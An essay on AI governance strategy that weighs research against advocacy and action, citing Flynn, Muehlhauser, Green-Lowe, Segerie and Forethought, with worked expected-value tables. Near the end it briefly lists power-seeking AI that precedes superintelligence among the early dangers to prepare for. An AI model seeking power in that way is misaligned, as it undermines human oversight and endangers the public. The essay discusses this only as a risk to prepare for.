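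Rozendal weakened this contrast in the comments by agreeing that just taking part in a system and observing it from inside isn't very risky, and that the danger comes from trying to change it without understanding it well enough. This reduces research's advantage, because people can also learn easily and fairly safely by working in a ministry or talking to its staff.

The authors acknowledged that strategy research could do harm. Researchers could discover or spread dangerous knowledge, or waste money and talent. They could also confuse people, for instance by exaggerating the uncertainty so that careful actors hold back while careless ones take the lead.

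A mistaken general conclusion can do more damage than a mistaken particular one, because more people follow it. In the grant example, a funder who overrated a study averaged 16 units a grant instead of 20. Over fifty grants that loses 200 units, even before counting any delay, which is more than the 170 units a good study would have added. Bostrom's ladder shows how such a mistake might arise. Researchers who published at the fifth step of the nanotechnology argument would have urged funders to launch a huge project immediately, but at the sixth step they would have urged funders to oppose it.

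There is some evidence that mistaken strategic ideas have done harm in AI safety. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), people in the field described mistakes they thought the movement had made. Common answers included relying too much on theoretical argument, supporting the leading AI companies and so feeding a race, and ignoring policy as a route to safety. Supporting a company because responsible people should develop the technology first is the third step of the nanotechnology ladder applied to AI. But the interviewees disagreed, and some blamed the movement for advocating an unhelpful pause, which is a complaint about action. A defender of strategy research could argue that more of it would have exposed the flaw in backing the companies.

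Strategy research seldom does harm directly, but its indirect harm is difficult to measure. The claim that strategy research corrects itself is weaker than it sounds, since Rozendal and colleagues concede that a project's value is hard to assess even after it ends. The harm is especially hard to see when researchers advise people to wait, because it consists of missed opportunities.

### Flynn's bottleneck

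Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (September 2017) gave the fullest argument for waiting. Flynn had been the Future of Humanity Institute's main recruiter for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme, though he wrote in a personal capacity. He thought a shortage of one kind of research was holding up almost everything else.

Flynn called it disentanglement research, meaning work on a field that has not yet settled its core concepts, questions and methods. He compared it to untangling knots in an enormous ball of fuzz. *How would you define disentanglement research* (2019) records Helen Toner's description of it as "structuring concrete agendas out of an amorphous blob of worries".

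Ben Garfinkel, who helped Flynn with the post, gave an example of an entangled question: how might AI development unfold, and how would the right policies differ in each case? Progress might be steady, as it was with industrial technology, or come in a sudden jump. Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler had each described a different course, and had trouble explaining to one another exactly what they meant. With a good set of scenarios, people could at least say that a policy would help in two of them and not in a third.

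Flynn expected each such advance to produce questions that ordinary researchers could study. The answers would then guide policy work, and a few successes could create work for dozens or hundreds of people. Until then, most of those people would have to wait.

The trouble was finding people who could do it. Flynn had tried and failed himself, and had watched people he considered much more capable struggle. He thought success took a particular aptitude that did not necessarily come with other talents. Good work was easy to recognise afterwards, but it was very hard to predict who would produce it, and the only useful sign he knew of was past success. He advised beginners to read around, find a topic and "do magic". If he was right, the practical case for giving strategy research the next million dollars is weaker, because funders would not know whom to hire.

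Flynn reported a wide consensus that, with a few exceptions, people should not yet propose concrete AI policies. Nobody knew whether a national AI laboratory, tighter intellectual property law or strict liability for AI accidents would be desirable. Mistakes would be hard to undo, since a group that has just lobbied for a law can't easily get the opposite law passed, and it is easier to start an arms race than to stop one. He also distrusted ordinary rules of thumb, because he had heard thoughtful people make at least minimally plausible arguments that openness and antitrust law might do harm and that invasive surveillance might help.

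Flynn's exceptions were to fund safety research, commit to developing AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added joint research projects between governments in fairly neutral countries. Miles Brundage, who had commented on Flynn's draft, pointed out that even these left much open. People may know that arms races are bad without knowing the best way to avoid one. A large international project could leak information or politicise the subject, and governments could instead subsidise existing developers that agree to inspections.

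Flynn thought that specialists in China, international relations, law or forecasting could already help with strategy research, and that research institutes badly needed managers and administrators. He advised others to study, build their skills and seek positions of influence, especially in the American federal government. If researchers untangled the questions late, a very large number of people might have only a short time to act, and they would have to be ready.

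### Windows that close first

Some reviewers of Flynn's draft disagreed about how many well-defined questions were already available. If there were plenty, researchers could study those without waiting for someone to disentangle the rest.

A commenter under Flynn's post accepted that early mistakes can be hard to reverse, but argued that the effects of inaction can be too. While careful people wait, others who care less about rigour or welfare get their policies adopted and gain the influence that comes from being early. China had published a national AI strategy a few months before, and Washington think tanks were starting AI programmes. The commenter argued that if AI strategists held back, less carefully considered policies would take the place of theirs. Early proposals would also attract criticism, which would improve them, and people could learn from early, reversible mistakes without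 doing much harm.

Another commenter doubted that the bottleneck would ever go away, because disentangling might never make the right goals clear enough. In some areas of policy, the opportunity to act might last only one to five years, so the commenter suggested it could be better to start, get feedback and adjust. A reply added that outsiders theorising about governments and companies would mostly produce nonsense, and that people learn about such institutions by working with them.

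Events have supported the worry about timing. By 2026 slowing AI had become a national political dispute, while Berger and Oehlsen were still uncertain what different policies would do. The chance to influence policy came before the clarity Flynn wanted. This doesn't prove that earlier proposals would have been good, and his advice to train people and place them in government was useful either way.

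People had noticed the lack of advice well before then. In January 2020, a reader of *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA* (O'Keefe, 2020) asked about a recent remark that the AI safety community had no actionable policy advice for the US President. O'Keefe had not thought much about the question but suggested an antitrust exemption for companies that cooperate on safety.

### What became of the thesis

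Flynn's post on the EA Forum is now labelled "No longer endorsed", but his cross-post on LessWrong, a related discussion site, is not. Flynn gave no reason or date for the label. He may have rejected the thesis, or he may only have thought that the advice was out of date, since the post advertised vacancies from 2017.

His career is compatible with both explanations. According to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*, he was the founding assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, and then a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Oxford centre is the kind of research group his post had called for, while CSET works closer to government.

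After 2017, people went into policy without waiting for researchers to disentangle the strategic questions. Toner, who had worked for GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and then moved to Beijing to learn about AI in China, helped build CSET. In 2021 the careers adviser 80,000 Hours treated strategy research and policy implementation as one career path in *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*. Its guide to *Working in US AI policy*, revised in 2023, recommends that a significant number of people build expertise in the subject. This is close to Flynn's advice, except that people no longer had to wait for strategists before using what they learned.

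The bottleneck remained in July 2021, when Muehlhauser wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that several people, including him, had tried to bring strategic clarity, but that it wasn't clear they had achieved much. He pointed readers to Flynn's post and gave similar advice about building credibility for a future "crunch time", when people would make the most important decisions about AI. But whereas Flynn had expected strategy to guide practical work, Muehlhauser recommended that most would-be strategists first gain experience in a government or a leading AI company, ideally both.

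The research Muehlhauser had found most informative included forecasts of AI progress and CSET's studies of how the world makes and trades computer chips. Much of it addressed fairly concrete questions, which supports the reviewers who thought some such questions were already worth answering. None of this research had made it much clearer which goals were worth pursuing.

The strategy-first view persisted after Flynn's version of it. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* argues that shorter timelines help because forecasting five or ten years ahead is much easier than forecasting twenty. Its author estimated that hundreds of people worked on alignment but fewer than 20 were mainly trying to combine estimates of timelines, the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment into one guide to action. Estimates of this kind are not very stable. In the comments, the author first expected AI to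 go from fairly ordinary systems to control of the world in a year or two, then revised this to a median of about three and a half years and a range of six months to fifteen years.

Shorter timelines also make delay more harmful, and the formula from the grant example shows how the two effects compare. Suppose a funder waits a year for a study, and researchers wrongly reject a tenth of good grants. With twenty years left and researchers who catch 30% of harmful grants, the expected value is 20.9 units. With five years left and researchers who catch 50%, it is 20.8. So even a large improvement in accuracy would only roughly make up for the lost time.

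Several people now keep Flynn's emphasis on preparation but put less weight on waiting. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while they build the capacity to deal with it later. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that political will, rather than ideas, is now in short supply. Caleb Watney, who heads public policy at Coefficient Giving, also wants to build capable institutions, but would develop policies at the same time. Watney explains in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that nobody knows when the important changes will become possible or who will be in power, so well-tested proposals need to be ready beforehand.

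## The view that acting teaches more than studying

A proposal is well tested only once someone has put it to the officials, engineers and executives who would have to carry it out. Some people think this contact is the main way to learn strategy, because whether a plan would help or harm depends on how particular institutions behave, and outsiders tend to get that wrong.

### What insiders know

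One argument for this view appeared in a comment under Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. Flynn had quoted Jade Leung, who suggested that useful disentanglement might include breaking a future scenario into hypotheses that don't overlap and together cover every possibility. The commenter, who had experience of the medical establishment, imagined ten clever outsiders doing this for medicine. They would "hallucinate some nonsense" that someone with years in the field could refute in minutes. AI strategy also depends on complex organisations, including governments, companies and parts of academia. If people understand such organisations best from the bottom up, the field needs experienced operators more than theorists. Operators are hard to find, so the commenter suggested that everyone else spend their time dealing with these institutions, or working inside them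 on less important matters.

The commenter's "if" is a supposition, and it is more plausible for some questions than for others. An official can tell a theorist in minutes that a ministry would never enforce a proposed rule. But nobody has years of experience with transformative AI, so the same official may know little about how the ministry would behave once AI systems could do most of its work. And if insiders can refute a bad hypothesis in minutes, theorists could simply show it to them. Another commenter similarly proposed that independent teams, each with a deep learning expert, a venture capitalist, a policy specialist, a historian and a few others, work on AI strategy to see whether they reached the same conclusions.

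Max, the commenter who thought researchers had found most of the crucial considerations they could reliably find, attributed this to a lack of data. Max thought little useful strategy research could be done without data or tactical work, and that effective altruists had already done most of it on existential risk. If much remained, Max would have expected to be able to name more valuable results from the previous five years, given the resources that the Future of Humanity Institute and others had put in. Earlier research had produced some, such as the insight that human activity poses a much greater existential risk than nature does. But the remaining questions seemed to Max either intractable or answerable only by someone who knew a particular organisation very well. Max expected progress to look like executives debating their company's strategy rather than Newton working out his mechanics.

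Much of the work Max wanted instead was also research, but more factual. Examples included fuller data on the inputs and outputs of AI development, a list of capability milestones for forecasters, and interviews with American officials about how they understand AI. Max guessed that there were between ten and a hundred such easy wins, but held the overall view weakly.

David Kristoffersson, who co-wrote Convergence's post with Rozendal and Shovelain, agreed that strategy research without any data is useless. But he thought a modest amount of data could support a lot of it, and that choosing which data to gather is itself a strategic question. The two sides therefore disagreed about how much strategy research to do relative to gathering data.

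Rozendal and colleagues also quoted advice from Allan Dafoe, then the director of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Dafoe thought people were too unsure which problems were central to look for the single best one, so newcomers should get a feel for the research landscape. When a reader asked how this differed from Convergence's position, the reply was that Dafoe probably wanted researchers to try to find anything of value. They would quickly learn whether they were good at it, and when there is plenty to discover, it matters more to start soon than to pick the right place to start.

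Dafoe's own words support the acting view less than that paraphrase does. In the interview the advice comes from, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he told listeners to find a part of the problem that suited them, tackle it and feed the result back to others in the field. He also said that disentangling the questions seemed to be the highest priority, although it was hard to do at scale. So his advice was about how to start doing research, and the quick feedback would come from other researchers. Colleagues can spot a confused argument, but they may all share the same mistaken belief about whether a policy would help or harm. Dafoe later moved closer to the decisions, and 80,000 Hours introduced him in a later interview as the director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

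### Observing a system and changing it

Convergence answers this view with the distinction Rozendal drew in replying to Max. People can easily learn a lot by observing a system from inside, but they can do lasting harm by trying to change one they don't understand.

A commenter under Flynn's post argued that the danger of mistakes is a reason to act early. If people can't foresee certain mistakes, they will make them sooner or later, and the later ones will probably be more serious, so it is better to make them early, while they are still reversible. The commenter admitted that people may not know which actions are reversible, and therefore recommended research on how early policy choices constrain later ones.

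Dafoe gave an example of a small act that might do great harm. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Dafoe thought the remark was off the cuff, since Putin made it at a televised event while congratulating students on their science projects. By Dafoe's account, Putin added that Russia would share its AI because a race would be dangerous, but the media focused on the first part. This worried Dafoe because a government may start to race if it merely believes its rival sees AI as a strategic prize. Nobody has shown that the remark started a race, but people who want to learn from small actions need to consider how far the effects of those actions could spread.

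### A pilot at a tenth of the scale

The earlier grant example can show when acting on a small scale is better than studying. The grant is worth 20 units if it is made at once, and 23.4 if it is studied first and a tenth of the value is lost to delay.

Suppose the funder instead spends a tenth of the money on a pilot and decides about the rest when the results come in. Waiting again reduces the value of the postponed spending by a tenth. If the pilot does a tenth of the good and a tenth of the harm, it is worth 2 units on its own. Suppose it also exposes half of the harmful grants and never makes a good grant look bad. The rest of the money is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 × (40 − 10) = 24.3 units, which brings the total to 26.3, more than the study is worth.

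That result depends on two assumptions. Let c be the probability that a harmful grant reveals itself in the pilot, and h the share of the full harm that the pilot does. The expected value is:

4 − 20h + 0.9 × [36 − 20(1 − h)(1 − c)]

The first two terms are the good and harm the pilot itself does. The square brackets contain the good still to come, minus the remaining harm from bad grants that the pilot did not expose.

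| Harmful grants the pilot exposes | Pilot does 10% of the full harm | Pilot does 50% | Pilot does 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4 | 26.4 | 16.4 |
| Half | 26.3 | 21.9 | 16.4 |
| One in ten | 19.8 | 18.3 | 16.4 |

In the left-hand column, the pilot beats the study if it exposes more than about 32% of harmful grants. In the right-hand column, the pilot is worse than making the whole grant at once, no matter how much it reveals, because it does all of the harm before the funder learns of it and delays most of the good.

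False alarms matter too, because some good policies work only at full scale and look like failures in a small trial. If a quarter of good grants look bad in the pilot, the pilot must expose about 82% of harmful grants to outperform the study, even when the pilot does only a tenth of the harm.

Meetings with a few officials satisfy both assumptions fairly well. What those officials say is some guide to what others will say, and a badly handled meeting usually does limited damage. Regulation does much worse on the first assumption. A central dispute about American AI rules is whether Chinese developers would slow down too or pull ahead. A trial of a light disclosure rule in one state would be too weak to cause either, so for that question c is close to zero. Even if companies complied at little cost, nobody would learn anything about China from the trial. Public warnings about an arms race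 may fail on the second assumption, because the first warning could do much of the damage.

### Reflection against more practice

No published experiment appears to compare acting and studying as ways of finding out whether an AI policy would do good. The nearest evidence comes from people learning ordinary jobs and founding small companies.

In *Learning by Thinking* (2014), Di Stefano, Gino and colleagues compared practising a task further with reflecting on practice already done. The 2023 revision covers ten experiments with 4,340 participants. When people could choose, most preferred to practise, which Di Stefano and colleagues think is often a mistake. Reflection helped most early in the learning curve, provided that people already had enough experience to reflect on, and its benefits could carry over to related tasks. How people reflected also seemed to matter.

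One of the experiments involved 101 customer service agents at Wipro BPO, an outsourcing company, according to Cognician's *The powerful role of reflection in individual learning*. Some agents practised until the end of each training day, while others stopped 15 minutes early to write about what they had learned. Dawn's *Keeping a diary can improve your skills* (2014) reports that those who wrote scored 23% higher on the final training test. That is a large effect for 15 minutes a day, but it comes from a single company and a test at the end of training.

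Another reason for caution is that Harvard revoked the tenure of one member of the research team, Francesca Gino, in 2025 after finding misconduct in other research. She denies the misconduct.

People in the experiments reflected on experience they already had. Even at face value, then, the results are closer to advice to pause now and then and write down what the work has taught you, and they don't favour the strategist who thinks first and meets officials later. Di Stefano (2018), in a summary under the same main title, said the gain came from reflection, which builds people's confidence that they can reach a goal. Confidence probably helps a trainee on the telephone. But someone who doesn't know whether a law would help or harm needs better judgment about the law, and extra confidence without it could make things worse.

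### Founders who theorised before they tested

The founders in the start-up trials faced decisions closer to strategy. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomised trials with 759 firms, two in Milan and one each in Turin and London. Founders in both groups attended the same number of training sessions and learned the same tools, including customer interviews, surveys and experiments. Innovation Growth Lab, which helped to fund the work, says that about 80% of the content was shared and that this covered experimentation and the possibility of changing direction.

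The instructors taught only one group to start from a theory of the problem, derive hypotheses from it and test those. The other founders could use the tools however they liked. One London founder in the theory group sold consumer electronics. His theory was that customers don't understand technical details and only want a problem solved, so he advertised some memory cards as solutions for specific devices and the others just as products. The cards advertised for specific devices sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

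Research assistants telephoned the founders about every four weeks, for nine months in London and up to 16 months elsewhere. About a third of all the firms abandoned their projects in that time. The training in theorising made founders 9.8 percentage points more likely to abandon their projects, and the trained founders gave up about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. The training also made founders 8.3 points more likely to make exactly one major change of product or customers, and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two.

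They also earned €6,999 more on average, in a sample with average revenue of €15,753. This figure is less certain because many firms earned nothing while one earned almost €1.5 million, and only the Turin trial showed a clear gain on its own.

Camuffo and colleagues count giving up as a good outcome because it stops people from spending money and time on poor ideas. That's reasonable, but nobody can observe what the abandoned projects would have earned. Camuffo and colleagues also suggest that founders who write down a theory become more aware that events could turn out differently, and so demand stronger evidence before committing. In AI policy, the same doubt could prevent a harmful campaign. It could also lead careful people to drop out and leave the decision to others, which Flynn's critics feared.

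Both groups gathered evidence from customers, so the trials can't show how well theorising works on its own. They favour testing with a theory over testing without one, which counts against the view that contact with customers is enough.

Even a fairly large experiment can mislead. In the first trial, with 116 firms, trained founders made more major changes of direction, but this result did not replicate in the later trials. People working on AI strategy are unlikely to have even ten comparable cases to learn from.

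A founder also finds out within weeks whether memory cards are selling, and can change direction several times in a year. If the company fails, the founders and their backers bear most of the loss. Someone who promotes a national AI law may wait years to learn its effect and may get only one attempt, and a mistake harms people who had no say in it. Rozendal told Max that companies can learn from their profits, while groups trying to reduce existential risk have nothing comparable.

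Campaigners in AI policy get some feedback quickly, such as whether officials return their calls, whether a bill passes and whether a company signs a commitment. But this feedback is mostly about tractability, and campaigners who learn from it will get better at passing harmful laws as well as good ones.

### Cases that would settle the question

A history of strategic conclusions would be better evidence than any of these experiments if it recorded who held each conclusion, what changed their minds and when. It would support the acting view if people had usually reversed a conclusion after learning something inside a government or an AI company that researchers had missed, and the case for research if someone had usually published the decisive argument first.

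Even Max agreed that the main ideas about existential risk came from research, which counts in its favour. But those ideas are mostly about which dangers deserve attention, and they don't settle whether a particular action reduces or increases a danger.

The support that people worried about AI gave to the leading companies is a useful case to investigate for that question. Some of them later concluded that their support had fed a race. If they changed their minds by watching the companies compete, that favors learning by acting. But Bostrom had already argued in 2014, using nanotechnology as his example, that if responsible developers are already ahead, more money only shortens the time left to prepare. A historian would need to find out whether anyone applied that argument to AI companies before they received the support, and whether the supporters heard it.

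## The view that research has taken the place of action

Some campaigners think AI safety as a whole fails to get its arguments to the people who need to hear them. They argue that the field already has policies worth passing, and that its members keep studying these policies when they should be winning votes for them.

Jason Green-Lowe made the fullest case for this view in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of forum posts. That year he directed the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws and that most of the large AI safety funders had refused to fund. In one post, "We're Not Advertising Enough", he estimated that American AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

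### Counting researchers and advocates

He made the estimate in a few hours, mostly from organisations' websites, by sorting people by job title. He put researchers, fellows and policy analysts in one group and people in government relations, communications or engagement in the other. He divided managers and support staff between the two, and left out technical researchers, government employees, field-builders and most professors. He didn't publish the list because some organisations prefer to keep a low profile, but he offered to show it to people with a good reason to see it.

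The ratio depends somewhat on who is counted. He excluded Epoch AI, which mostly measures and forecasts AI progress, and his own organisation. Counting Epoch's 22 staff as researchers would raise the ratio to 4.0, while counting all ten of his own staff as advocates would lower it to 3.1. Researchers also do some advocacy, but he calculated that the ratio would still be almost three to one if they all spent a tenth of their time on it and were half as effective as professional advocates. So researchers probably outnumbered advocates by a wide margin.

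Green-Lowe thinks advocates should outnumber researchers, because policy research helps only by making advocates more effective. He compares researchers to surveyors, whom a crew of 1,000 builders with 300 acres should employ but a crew of two should not, since two builders will be lucky to finish a couple of houses in a year however neatly they lay out the plot. He also ranks work by its distance from a change in AI companies' incentives. Officials who pass and enforce laws are at level 0, advocates at level 1, people who draft bills at level 2, commentators on other people's proposals at level 3, and theorists at level 4. If each level passed its work on successfully half the time, only one theoretical paper in sixteen would affect a law.

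Because the country had fewer than 60 advocates, he doubted that anyone should write commentary full time, though he would keep perhaps 10% to 20% of the field drafting bills. He wanted funders to double or triple the budgets of existing advocacy groups and commit money for several years, since experienced lobbyists with mortgages rarely join a group that may soon close. He would also pay headhunters and train new advocates and managers. He thought researchers who wouldn't change jobs should spend eight hours getting each paper that took four weeks to write to someone with the authority to act on it.

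### Quality times power

This view rests on the claim that the field no longer lacks good policies. Green-Lowe describes the value of the field's work as roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. If P is close to zero, improving Q achieves almost nothing.

The formula alone doesn't determine how many people should do each job. Suppose the same 258 people could be researchers or advocates, and P rises in proportion to the number of advocates. The table compares the value of their work under two assumptions about research, with the value under today's staffing set at 100. In the right-hand column, doubling the number of researchers improves the ideas by only about a quarter.

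| Staffing | Quality rises in proportion to researchers | Quality rises with the cube root of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Today (3.6 researchers per advocate) | 100 | 100 |
| One researcher per advocate | 148 | 199 |
| One researcher per three advocates | 111 | 237 |

An even split between researchers and advocates does better than today's staffing in both columns. Three advocates per researcher is best only if extra researchers add little, as Green-Lowe believes they do.

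Both columns assume that Q is positive, since campaigning harder for a harmful policy does more damage, as Muehlhauser pointed out. Green-Lowe is confident that it is positive. His preferred laws would make a developer check with an outside party, such as an auditor, insurer or regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model. He thinks deep uncertainty is appropriate only when a field is new, and that anyone who still doubts such laws should name a specific harm that might outweigh the benefit.

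In his cost-benefit calculation, he put the yearly cost of his group's model bill at about $60 million for the government and $1 billion for industry. If a life is worth $1 million, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a billion people is worth $1 trillion, which makes the cost trivial. But if the bill also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a billion deaths, perhaps by handing the lead to a less careful developer, that would cancel the $1 trillion benefit. The case for the bill therefore depends almost entirely on whether it raises or lowers the risk, and hardly at all on the cost of compliance.

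Green-Lowe did address some specific harms. He thinks that companies are bluffing when they threaten to move abroad, and that sensible rules would help the United States keep its lead by preventing needless transfers of technology. The second point is part of the dispute about China that Muehlhauser raised and that politicians were still having in 2026.

He is more persuasive about what officials don't know. In December 2024 at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a representative's district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. Another strategy paper wouldn't have helped the director or those offices.

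### The campaigners of 2026

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, wants at least one advocate, and perhaps three, for every researcher in American AI governance. *The current bottleneck is political will* takes its estimate of today's ratio from Green-Lowe, so Segerie's call and Green-Lowe's rely on the same figure and don't confirm each other.

Segerie's evidence is mostly about measures that companies and governments know of but don't use. The highest score SaferAI had given any AI company for risk management was 35%. A company could have scored 59% without any new ideas, by copying the best existing practice of every competitor. Segerie's team also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance and found that fewer than 1% mentioned existential risk. A reader who used a looser test found that 7% raised loss of control or a similar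 concern.

Gabriel Alfour, of the British campaign group ControlAI, makes a harsher accusation. He argues in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (Alfour, 2026) that the community keeps inventing respectable alternatives to telling lawmakers that AI could cause human extinction. Experts had warned his group that politicians wouldn't listen, but in little more than a year it briefed over 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 of them supported its campaign for binding regulation.

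A commenter counted only 35 members of the House of Commons, which has 650, among the 112 signatories. The commenter looked up five of them at random and found that only one had spoken publicly about the dangers of superintelligence. Alfour replied that the campaign had also led to two debates in the House of Lords, and Segerie, who does similar work in France, called the result impressive. The signatures show that the experts were wrong about politicians refusing to listen. They are much weaker evidence that those politicians would vote for a law that cost companies money, or that the law would help.

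Others want to reach the public as well. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, researchers, executives and policymakers have mostly discussed AI safety behind closed doors, and reaching the public may require advocates to give up some control of their message. But people can misjudge how neglected a subject is. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* argued in 2025 that the forum LessWrong barely touched governance and outreach, though a reply guessed that they made up about 15% of its posts and might be tied for its most popular topic.

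### Why research might win for bad reasons

Researchers have several advantages in raising money that have little to do with how much good they do. A useless paper is less likely to embarrass its funder than a clumsy campaign. American donors can deduct gifts to charities, but charities may do only limited lobbying. Gifts to groups that lobby freely aren't deductible, and many foundations avoid making them.

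Grantmakers may also prefer what they know. Green-Lowe estimated that the teams deciding on AI safety grants had about four people with an academic style of thinking for every political advocate. Research also suits many people who enter the field, since it mostly means reading and writing alone, and it brings status. Segerie writes that "There is no h-index for minds changed", referring to a common score for academics' citations.

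The wish to look respectable can weaken advocacy as well. Segerie was invited to sign a joint submission by about ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI. The final text named no specific risk because its drafters feared officials would stop reading if it did. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission.

These incentives could explain why funders would support too much research, but they don't show that funders do. Campaigners have interests as well. Green-Lowe's series was partly an appeal for money for his own group, and Segerie tells readers to discount his argument because he runs an organisation that does this kind of work.

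### Which research is the charge about?

Even if there are too many governance researchers, there may be too few strategy researchers. The papers Green-Lowe gives as examples of theory include an overview of catastrophic risks, a forecast of AI's effect on productivity, and a comparison of ways to develop safety tests. None of them is about whether a campaign for regulation would do more good than a campaign for something else. He complained in a reply to a reader that most governance research doesn't address how well different strategies work. He added that he would never criticise someone for looking for a much better strategy, provided they studied senators, their donors and their chiefs of staff.

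To reach one researcher per advocate, about 73 of the 202.5 researchers would have to move into advocacy. 80,000 Hours thinks only dozens of people worldwide work full time on AI macrostrategy, so funders could make that change without moving any of them. The surveyor comparison also works differently for strategy research, which matters even when few people are acting. Two builders can line up their houses without help, but they still need to know that the plot won't flood.

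The campaigners also disagree about strategy. Alfour calls persuasion the easiest step, because lawmakers naturally care about staying alive once they know the danger. Segerie thinks a single meeting achieves almost nothing. He cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the best persuasion methods tested, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. ControlAI talks about extinction from the start, while Segerie mentions evidence that people may come to worry about AI through subjects they already care about, such as jobs or mental health. A movement that tripled its advocates before settling this could spend a lot of money repeating the wrong message. Segerie accepts the point and would fund research on what convinces officials, as well as research that might prove his argument wrong.

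### Campaigns that create opponents

Advocates can also make their own cause harder to win. In 2024 the governor of California vetoed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and made developers assess risks before releasing a model. Opposition to such rules became better organised the same year. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) admitted that he hadn't predicted opposition on that scale and that Coefficient Giving, which he runs, had spent too slowly on technical safety. He was unsure how much of the opposition was inevitable, but wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped in avoidable ways. He noted that the original version of the California bill seemed to have mobilised at least some thoughtful and influential opponents.

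Green-Lowe responds to this kind of worry by saying he thinks any serious proposed law will meet opposition, so waiting only postpones it. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, and at least one would notice any bill during the months it takes to pass. That explains why companies resist, but Berger was describing people whom a particular draft had provoked, and who might not have objected to a different one. Advocates could have found out about these objections in weeks by showing the text to likely critics first, which is closer to tactics research than to macrostrategy.

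Ben Landau-Taylor doubts the AI safety movement's whole direction. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), first published in Palladium Magazine, he agrees with Schmied that the movement helped to start leading AI companies, and blames its warnings about how powerful AI would be. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a 2015 conference, and within months both were among the founders of OpenAI. Landau-Taylor expects governments to react as the entrepreneurs did, speeding up AI development for military use once officials believe that AI will decide the future.

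He had raised the danger with two leaders of the movement in 2013. Both thought it quite plausible that their campaign would make things worse, and neither offered a reason to expect more good than harm. This is his memory of private conversations, but if it is accurate, campaigners knew about a possible crucial consideration and went ahead without studying it, a problem that more advocates wouldn't have solved.

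Landau-Taylor also thinks nobody knows whether delay would help or hurt. If American institutions are getting less competent, they might be less able to cope with advanced AI that arrives later. He offers little evidence for the decline he asserts. A commenter on the EA Forum's post of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* agreed with some of his criticism, but replied that slower progress would leave more time to respond to early accidents and fix mistakes. This argument holds even if governments don't improve, so long as they can learn from a visible failure.

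Research can also backfire. Schmied's list of harms includes safety work that speeds up AI, and *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI over the past decade and helped the three leading companies push ahead in the name of safety. But this criticism applies to technical research, and a paper on audit rules is unlikely to make a model more capable.

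### What a head count leaves out

A head count can show how a field divides its jobs, and repeated counts would show whether the balance was changing. Evidence that research had taken the place of action would also have to show that the same people or money would otherwise have gone into campaigns. The Center for AI Policy ran out of money and closed later in 2025, while some research groups received tens of millions of dollars. But the center had also hired too quickly and lost two founding members, so funders may have doubted the group more than its method.

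Comparing similar campaigns that did and didn't study strategy first would be more informative. ControlAI's plan would suit this test because others can copy it. In Canada, a single campaigner used it to form a cross-party group of MPs and prompt parliamentary hearings. A funder could pick a dozen legislatures and randomly choose half where campaigners would start at once. In the other half, campaigners would first spend three months studying what to ask for and whom it would antagonise. Random assignment matters because groups that choose to study first are probably richer and more cautious, and might do better anyway.

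The funder would then record which bills passed, who organised against them, and how often campaigners changed or dropped their demands. Dropping a demand could be the best result, as it sometimes was for founders in the start-up trials. With a dozen legislatures, the trial could detect only a large difference, and counting passed bills would give a group credit for a harmful law. Independent experts could also judge each law a few years later, without knowing which campaigns had studied first, but they would be as uncertain as everyone else about whether it did more good than harm.

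## The view that most strategy questions can wait for better AI

A randomised trial of campaigns would pay people to study for three months before acting. Some strategists expect that within a few years AI systems will do this kind of research faster and in much larger amounts. They conclude that people should now study mainly the questions they need answered before then, and leave the rest for later.

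Three researchers at Forethought, a macrostrategy group, have worked this view out in detail. They note that the field has many more open questions than its few researchers can answer in time. At some point AI, helped by growing public attention, will greatly increase the amount of strategy research humanity can do. If nobody needs a finding until after that point, working it out today may be worth orders of magnitude less than it seems. They conclude that researchers should concentrate on decisions people will face before the extra capacity arrives, or on making that capacity arrive sooner and work better.

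The argument assumes that AI progress will be fairly continuous, so that small upheavals come before large ones. Otherwise people would have no time to use moderately advanced AI to prepare for very advanced AI.

### A hundred times today's capacity

The Forethought researchers divided early questions from late ones at a point a month or two after strategic research capacity reaches 100 times its present level, to give the new capacity time to produce something. They guessed that this point is about five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years.

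At 100 times today's rate, one month of research would equal about eight years of the present field's work, and two months would equal almost 17. That is only about two to three times what people would have produced during the five-year wait. So work done now on a question that needs an answer just after the marker keeps a fair part of its value. The enormous discount applies to questions that need answers much later.

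They sort the questions that can't wait into five clusters:

- Understanding the early period, including how AI and its industry will develop and what they will do to institutions.
- Preparing for early dangers, such as AI that seeks power before it is superintelligent, coups, engineered pandemics, or the failure of existing checks and balances.
- Looking somewhat further ahead, to learn what position people should want to be in when the early period ends and which actions will be hard to reverse.
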